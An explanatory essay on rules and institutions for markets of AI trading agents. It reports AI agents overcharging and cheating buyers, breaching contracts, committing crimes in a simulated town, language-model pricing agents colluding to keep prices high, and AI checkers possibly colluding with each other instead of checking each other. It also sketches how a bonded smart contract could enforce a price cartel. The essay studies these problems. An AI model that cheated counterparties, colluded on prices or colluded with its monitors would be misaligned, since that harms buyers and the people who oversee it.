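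Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the sellers can tell which. An expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and fixes either kind, while a cheap one costs 2 and fixes only small problems. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

With no rules and a single round of trade, sellers without special instructions always planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. No buyer dealt with them, so the market collapsed. When Erlei and Meub introduced liability, which required a seller to solve the buyer's problem, every buyer entered the market.

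Liability made trade possible without making the sellers honest. They still charged the higher price whenever they could, but this only moved money from buyers to sellers. With prices of about 8 for either treatment, a buyer whose problem was sure to be solved gained 10 − 8 = 2, slightly more than it would have gained by not trading. The seller, whose average cost was 4, gained 8 − 4 = 4. Buyers no longer had to guess the seller's intentions and only had to compare the price with the value of a solved problem, which was 10.

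This was a very strong form of liability because the software made it impossible to leave a problem unsolved. A court can only order compensation later, if the buyer discovers and can prove the fraud.

Reputation had no consistent effect. In markets that ran for 16 rounds without liability, Erlei and Meub compared buyers who could recognise a seller from earlier rounds with buyers who couldn't. The group could have earned $24 a round if sellers had been honest.

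| Sellers' instructions | Group's income per round when buyers can't recognise sellers | When they can |
|---|---|---|
| **No stated objective** | About $14.60 | About $20.10 |
| **Maximise your own payoff** | About $15 | $9.75 |

Reputation helped in the first case and did harm in the second, although the sellers' instructions differed only in their stated objective. The buyers mostly looked for low prices and kept returning to sellers who cheated them. They could judge sellers only from their own experience, so the experiment doesn't test a shared record like the cotton trade's list of defaulters.

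A rule that sellers could charge only for the treatment they had actually provided did little good either, and with uninstructed sellers it reduced the group's income. In earlier experiments with people, both this rule and reputation helped more reliably. Telling the sellers to care about the buyers or about total income worked best. This nearly eliminated cheating, but the sellers who cared only about total income set prices so low that they lost money. A buyer also can't check what instructions a seller's agent has.

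### When contracts got in the way

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several institutions in a simulated marketplace of 18 agents and reached almost the opposite conclusion to CoopEval about contracts. Over 200 rounds, the agents completed 12,563 trades in the basic market and only 2,717 when they could sign contracts with a penalty for breach. They breached 708 of the 3,330 signed contracts that fell due, about one in five.

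Contracts worked differently in the two studies. In CoopEval, signing was free and the agreed payments were made automatically. In the marketplace, one agent had to propose a contract, the other had to review and sign it, and both then had to carry it out. Each step gave an agent another chance to refuse. The agents saw the penalty as a risk, and those that had suffered from one breach became less willing to sign again. They could also trade without a contract, whereas CoopEval's players almost always cheated when they had no institution to use. Agents can't benefit from contracts they avoid, although the number of trades doesn't show how many were worth making.

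Other institutions failed for reasons familiar to human traders. When agents had to pay to punish a cheat, they left the punishment to others, and this arrangement performed worst. Agents rarely used a court that checked complaints against a public ledger, charged a filing fee and punished false complaints. Milgrom and colleagues had to overcome similar problems in their model.

A mediator worked much better. If both sides handed it the trade, it guaranteed that both would perform. Agents made 42.2% of their trades without it, and nobody cheated in those either. Ng and Shen suggest that honest agents could insist on the mediator, so cheats had nothing to gain. Or agents may have traded directly only with partners they already trusted.

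The mediator resembles an escrow program that never makes a mistake, which is realistic for a swap of two digital tokens but not for a sale of physical goods, such as a box of hinges.

Rules can also matter a great deal when nobody can cheat. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, gave four buyers and four sellers fixed values and costs and changed only how they traded. The best possible result was three trades with a total gain of 120. The agents achieved 56.4% of that gain when they bargained in random pairs, and 88.6% when they all submitted sealed offers and a program matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices.

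The matching program found the right partners for the agents, which they did badly by themselves, and it did so without any punishment. Who profited also depended on the rule. Buyers got 84% of the gains when sellers set the prices, but 14% when buyers set them. In both cases, the side setting the price offered the other side too good a deal. These figures are averages across four models, whose results differed a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% of the possible gain with the matching program but only 35% in a continuous auction, where agents took turns to post or accept offers.

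### Refusing an action or punishing it

Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating is better than punishing it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) also tests prevention against punishment, in a simulated town. Ten agents work, talk, vote and earn credits, and can also punch, intimidate, steal and burn down buildings. The researchers ran the town 79 times, always with a single Grok model, because Grok agents had been the most violent in an earlier simulation they copied.

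To prevent crime, software checked every action against a rule before carrying it out and refused the four types of action that counted as crimes. In the eight runs that used this rule in the first two studies, the software refused 124 attempts and no crimes took place. This result follows from the design, because an agent can't steal if the command to steal does nothing, whatever model the agent runs on.

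Agents could report crimes, and the town punished the offender if the report was proven. In one version, chance decided whether a report was proven, at rates based on real police statistics. In the other, every action left a signed record, so any report of a real crime was proven.

| Two-day runs, five of each version | Proof by chance | Proof from a signed record |
|---|---|---|
| **Crimes** | 154 | 118 |
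| **Reports** | 50 | 39 |
| **Reports proven** | 42% | 92% |
| **Crimes by agents other than the main offender** | 28 | 11 |

The record seems to have deterred most agents to some extent, although they had also read in their prompt that proof was certain, and that alone may have deterred them. It didn't deter the main offender, an agent called Anchor, which committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Criminals also attacked agents that had reported them.

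Hyland-Wood and colleagues infer that sanctions may not change an AI agent's behaviour unless they change its prompt. The evidence for this is weak. Anchor's profile instructed it to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its reasoning it treated being reported as more conflict. The sanctions were also too small to deter intimidation. By the researchers' rough calculation, an agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so even if every report were proven, the expected loss was about 69 points, and an agent that calculated perfectly would also have kept intimidating others. The penalty would have had to exceed about 240 points to deter it.

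Another study in the same paper examined who should run the checks. It divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the town. When the host was honest, its checks prevented every crime. When the host cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes and rejected all 42 complaints about them. It also convicted innocent agents on all 55 reports it had invented.

In the alternative setup, each organisation kept a copy of the record, and an action took effect only if the other two accepted it. The same tricks then did not work. The comparison is relevant to real markets because a marketplace operator that also judges disputes could cheat in much the same way as the host.

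The experiment also tested, under favourable conditions, a product in which the authors have an interest. Two of the three designed the protocol behind the shared record, and all three designed its system of rules. They registered their plans in advance and published all the runs, which limits selective reporting, but they chose which tricks the cheating host would try. Nobody attacked the protocol, and no two organisations conspired against the third. If every other organisation must accept an action, one of them could presumably also block a competitor's honest trades.

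Software can refuse an invalid action only if it can detect it. It could stop the furniture maker's agent from paying £2.40 for a hinge, or a wholesaler from selling the same token twice, but it couldn't stop the wholesaler from shipping bent hinges. Blocking one kind of harm may also lead to another. In one run, agents that had used up a permitted number of intimidations started punching people.

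### What carries over to real markets

The studies use the same words for quite different arrangements, so it helps to compare who or what did the enforcing.

| Study | What the agents faced | Who enforced it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sajja and colleagues | An order not to breach, or a warning about lost business | Nobody | Breaches fell from 16–90% of games to 2.8–13.1% |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Contracts with side payments | The game's software | The score rose from 7% to 80% |
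| Tewolde and colleagues | Detailed records of past conduct | The other agents | The score rose from 7% to 23% |
| Wyse and colleagues | Contracts in code | The game's software | Both agents finished in 79% of games instead of 61% |
| Wyse and colleagues | Contracts in words | An AI judge and the game's software | Both finished in 46% of games instead of 61% |
| Erlei and Meub | A duty to solve the buyer's problem | The market's software | All buyers took part instead of none |
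| Ng and Shen | Contracts with a penalty for breach | The simulation | Trades fell from 12,563 to 2,717 |
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues | A ban on criminal actions | Software that refused them | No crimes in eight runs |
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues | Sanctions after a proven report | The town's software, if an agent reported the crime | The main offender carried on |

Most of the large improvements came when software made cheating impossible or automatically unprofitable. These improvements should carry over to any real transaction that a program can check and execute, such as a swap of two tokens, because they depend very little on how the agents think. But this result is the least surprising, and it doesn't show what happens when enforcement is imperfect.

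The contract in the prisoner's dilemma shows how much enforcement matters. If the software collects the payment of 2 only with probability *q*, cheating a cooperator earns 3 − 2*q* on average, while honesty earns 2. Cheating is therefore more profitable again once *q* falls below one half. A larger payment would help only if the cheat had the money. For a buyer who would have to sue abroad to get a refund on a $20 lamp that never arrived, *q* is close to zero. CoopEval's 80% is therefore evidence only for contracts that somebody can enforce cheaply.

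The findings about the agents' behaviour are more surprising, but may not hold for later models. The models tested ignored good reputations, overlooked gaps in their contracts and avoided a contract that took several steps to sign. Developers could train models out of all three habits, and CoopEval's simulated competition suggests that users might abandon the worst models anyway. A marketplace that opens next year should test the models its customers use rather than rely on these rankings.

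The high rates of cheating may also not carry over to real firms. ContractSim and CoopEval told the models to maximise their own payoff and gave them no reason to care about anyone else. A real firm's agent may have broader instructions, and its owner has a reputation, customers and money to protect. ContractSim's customer gained an average of only $22 a game from its breaches. A business that expected to lose a customer worth $500 over an unpaid bill would tell its agent to pay.

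That reasoning fails when nobody can trace the owner, and none of these experiments included owners. The sanctions in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town applied to the program itself, which had no savings and worked for no one. Law would usually make the firm running the agent pay, and the firm could then change the agent's prompt. A more useful experiment would give real firms or people a stake in the result, let them write their agents' instructions, and vary whether a cheated partner could recover money from them.

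## Where enabling rules are unnecessary and where they fall short

Contracts, registers and courts cost money to run, and some groups of AI agents can do without them. If the furniture maker uses one agent to track stock and another to schedule the assembly line, the two don't need a contract, because the firm can give both the same goal and overrule either. The demand for enabling rules therefore depends on how much agents with different owners deal with each other.

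### Orders instead of contracts

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using the market has a cost. Somebody has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each deal, and a manager who can tell an employee what to do avoids much of this. But managing gets harder as a firm grows, so a firm takes on more work only until organising one more task costs as much as buying it from someone else.

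Suppose a furniture maker needs a batch of cabinet doors painted. The painting itself costs the same either way, but arranging it with an outside painter costs £60 and managing it in-house costs £80, so the firm hires the painter. If AI cuts these costs to £10 and £30, the firm will still hire the painter. If AI instead cuts the cost of in-house management to £5, the firm will paint the doors itself, using an internal order rather than a contract with another company.

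Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI could enlarge firms. Human firms stop growing partly because people pass on information slowly and may shirk. AI agents exchange information almost instantly, and designers can in principle give them goals that leave no reason to shirk. A firm can also copy an improvement in one agent to all its others, which favours firms that already run many. They describe a model in which an economy of many specialised firms suddenly becomes one of a few large firms, each working in many industries.

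They also expect agents to make searching and bargaining cheaper, which favours buying from outsiders. Nobody seems to have measured which cost is falling faster. Agents could exchange far more messages than today while a smaller share of their dealings is with agents that have different owners. If a few large firms did most of the work, they would still need contracts with one another, but they would need shared registers and reputations less than many strangers would.

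Agents with the same owner won't necessarily cooperate, since designers can't be sure what goals their agents are pursuing. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2022 experiment by Haupt and colleagues in which learning agents cooperated better when they could make formal contracts. A firm might manage its agents with such contracts, enforced by its own software.

These internal arrangements needn't look like a market. Gurney thinks human institutions are a small sample of the possible ones, but accepts that a careful search might keep turning up the familiar kinds.

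### Agents that read each other's code

Agents with different owners might also manage without law if they could inspect each other's code before acting. The simplest example is Moshe Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

Two copies of this program form a program equilibrium, meaning that neither owner would gain by switching to a different program. In the prisoner's dilemma over the hinges, an owner who switched would get at most 1 instead of 3. But the two programs must match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that if one owner adds even a comment, which has no effect on what the program does, the other program will cheat.

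*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that can cooperate without being identical, because each looks for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study a version with a limit on the proof's length. The program cooperates if it finds a proof within the limit and otherwise cheats. If the limit is high enough, two such programs both find a proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other. Nobody can exploit them, because they cooperate only when they have proved that their partner will too.

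A program could instead simulate its partner, but the partner may simulate the program in turn, so the process needs a way to stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a version in which each program cooperates without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise does whatever its simulated partner does. If that probability is 10%, two players need a chain of about ten runs on average. With three players at the same probability, each run starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the simulations can multiply without end.

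All this assumes that each side sees the exact program the other will run, and that neither owner can replace their program afterwards. Duclaux and colleagues call this a strong assumption. In practice, an agent may only be able to send its partner test questions, or may know only which company built the partner. Even when both sides have full access, two programs that always cheat are also in equilibrium, so the owners still have to settle on a cooperative pair.

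Reading code also can't establish facts outside the computer, such as whether the hinges are straight. The method works best for purely digital exchanges, many of which an escrow program can already handle.

Cooperation between agents isn't always welcome. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI systems meant to check one another's work might collude instead. In their simulations, programs that knew more about each other cooperated more.

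### Two winners and a larger loss

Suppose a deal earns two agents' principals 10 each and costs other people 30. The parties gain 20 between them, but society loses 10. Contract law usually enforces such a deal unless it is illegal, because a contract needs only the consent of the parties, not of everyone it affects.

The victims could in theory pay the parties a little over 20 to call off the deal. But if 300 people lose 0.10 each, it isn't worth anyone's time to organise the payment. Even if AI agents could organise it for almost nothing, each victim would rather let the others pay.

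Making the parties pay for the harm deters them if they expect to lose more than the 20 they gain. If the penalty is the full harm of 30, they must be caught more than two thirds of the time. If they are caught half the time, the penalty must be above 40.

Better tools for making deals can increase the harm that deals do to other people. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to each side, but arranging it costs each side 12, so neither goes ahead. If agents cut that cost to 1 each, both sides go ahead and gain 9, while other people lose 30. The same savings also make small deals worthwhile, such as licensing a single photograph.

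Price fixing is a common case. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market where four sellers each make a product for $1, treating the model's units as dollars. When they compete, they charge about $1.33 and each earns 8 cents per potential customer. If they all charge the monopoly price of about $2.05, each earns 20 cents. But if one then cuts its price to $1.50, it earns 34 cents and the others earn 8 cents each.

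The sellers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma of their own, and the law helps buyers by refusing to enforce agreements to fix prices. But a smart contract could enforce such an agreement. Each seller could post a bond of 20 cents per potential customer and forfeit it if it cut its price. A seller that cheated would end up with 14 cents instead of 20. The oracle would only have to read prices from the sellers' websites, which is much easier than inspecting hinges.

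Sellers who meet repeatedly may not even need the bond. If one price cut would end the high prices permanently, a seller who cuts gains 14 cents now and loses 12 cents in every later round. Keeping the price high pays if the discount factor *d* is at least 0.14/0.26, or about 0.54. If the others take three rounds to notice the cut, *d* must be at least 0.81. Public records, lasting names and frequent trade help honest merchants trust one another, but they also help a cartel catch and punish a seller who undercuts it.

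### Pricing software that avoids price wars

Pricing software can learn to keep prices high without any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put pairs of simple learning programs in a simulated market. Each program chose among 15 prices, remembered only the two prices from the last round, and learned by trial and error which price earned most after each pair. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they couldn't communicate.

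The programs captured 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, depending on how the researchers set the learning process. In one typical setting, they captured 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both usually returned to the old price within five to seven rounds. The price war made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the programs were set to give little weight to future profits, the extra profit mostly disappeared, which is further evidence that the threat of punishment kept prices high.

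The programs learned this slowly, taking about 850,000 rounds on average in one typical case, or 97 years at one price an hour.

Language models need much less time to arrive at high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds with instructions to maximise long-run profit, and quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher when the prompt stressed profit again than when it mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. When the researchers replaced some agents' plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, those agents charged more. A 2026 update reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

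The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) couldn't see which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden shifts in how stations set prices, such as changing them more times a day or responding faster to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two such shifts came within four weeks of each other, and about 20% of stations met this test.

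Stations that expect higher profits for other reasons may also be more likely to adopt the software. To allow for this, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, report in a shorter article of the same title that adoption raised profit margins by roughly 15%. Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose by almost 40% if every station adopted and didn't rise if only some did. This suggests weaker competition rather than just better forecasting, although the researchers couldn't determine whether the stations used the same software.

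It is less clear how far this would spread to markets of different AI agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in a simulated market of agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two that value long-run profit** | 22% |
| **One that values long-run profit and one that doesn't** | 10% |
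| **Two with unequal access to market data** | 7% |
| **A larger and a smaller model** | 21% |
| **Three that value long-run profit** | 36% |
| **Four** | 11% |
| **Five** | 3% |

Using models from different companies may not reduce collusion much. In Lee's market, mixed groups of agents were on average about as collusive as groups running a single model. Four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available to a cartel, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. These were each company's cheapest models with little or no reasoning, so the ranking may not apply to stronger ones.

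The information agents receive also affects the prices they set. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set a new price every round. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and revised their prices only occasionally moved towards competitive prices.

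Clark and Ershov note that most countries' competition laws don't cover high prices that software learns to charge without an agreement, because authorities look for communication between competitors. If agents negotiated a cartel in writing, their messages and signed records would be good evidence against their owners. Firms therefore have a reason to let their software learn high prices instead.

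### When many agents make the same mistake

Trade can also harm outsiders when nobody is colluding. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Hadfield and Koh write that automated trading probably made the fall worse. They cite Kirilenko and colleagues, who found that automated traders could take on less risk than traditional dealers and so couldn't absorb the heavy selling.

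The institutions that let people trade were working during the crash. Sellers owned their shares, buyers could pay, and computers matched their orders in a common format. Exchanges later cancelled many trades made at absurd prices, much as Quoine tried to do with its ether trades. But a rule about individual trades can't prevent a crash that results from thousands of reasonable decisions to sell.

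Copies of one AI model could create a similar danger. Suppose that 100 firms use purchasing agents, and each agent has a 1% chance of misreading a new kind of price list. On average one firm makes the mistake, whether or not the agents' errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more firms err is less than one in a million. But if all 100 agents are copies that make the same errors, there is a 1% chance that every firm errs at once. An insurer that could easily cover one firm's loss might fail if it had to cover all 100.

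Such errors can also distort prices for people who don't use agents. Hadfield and Koh point out that small buyers' mistakes cancel out only if those mistakes are independent and not biased in the same direction. If thousands of agents wrongly prefer the same hinge, its price rises for everyone.

### Who should be allowed to trade

One response is to let agents into a market only if they accept restraints. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments may need to license agents for sensitive work, much as they license doctors, or admit them only to approved platforms that can monitor them. This helps when victims don't know they have been harmed, because nobody has to complain. Such restraints can also act faster than a lawsuit. During the Flash Crash, the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards.

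Telling agents to follow the rules may not be enough. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which an outside enforcement system reduced collusion between language models, while a ban written only into their prompts did not.

Clark and Ershov propose that authorities test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish a rival's price cuts. Such a test is hard to design because a competitive seller also cuts its price when a rival does. The test would have to check whether the price later rises again, and why. The results also depend on the prompt and data an agent receives, so each firm's version of a model would need its own test, and probably another after every major change.

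The opposing view is that adding restraints to the basic systems that make trade possible burdens honest traders and protects established firms. Suppose the test costs £20,000. For a seller with a million orders, that is 2p an order, but for a workshop with 1,000 orders it is £20. If the cost drove two of five sellers out of a market like Keppo and colleagues', a test meant to prevent collusion could make it worse, raising prices from 3% above the competitive level to 36%. A short list of approved models would also mean that more agents run the same model and make the same mistakes.

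This objection is strong against expensive licences but much weaker against an automatic pause, which costs honest traders almost nothing on an ordinary day. Requiring firms to keep records of their agents' prices and instructions is also fairly cheap, and would let competition authorities investigate later. Later investigation is useful against price fixing because the damage builds slowly, but a crash does its damage too quickly for it to help.

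Marketplaces could discourage high prices without excluding anyone, for example by giving more prominence to sellers that cut their prices. Keppo and colleagues mention this proposal but note that its designers had simpler pricing programs in mind. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may also be reluctant to push prices down.

It would make sense to exempt small sellers from costly collusion tests, since a workshop with many competitors can't do much to raise the market price. But exempting them from automatic pauses would be a mistake, because a thousand workshops using the same model could flood a market with orders as easily as one large firm.
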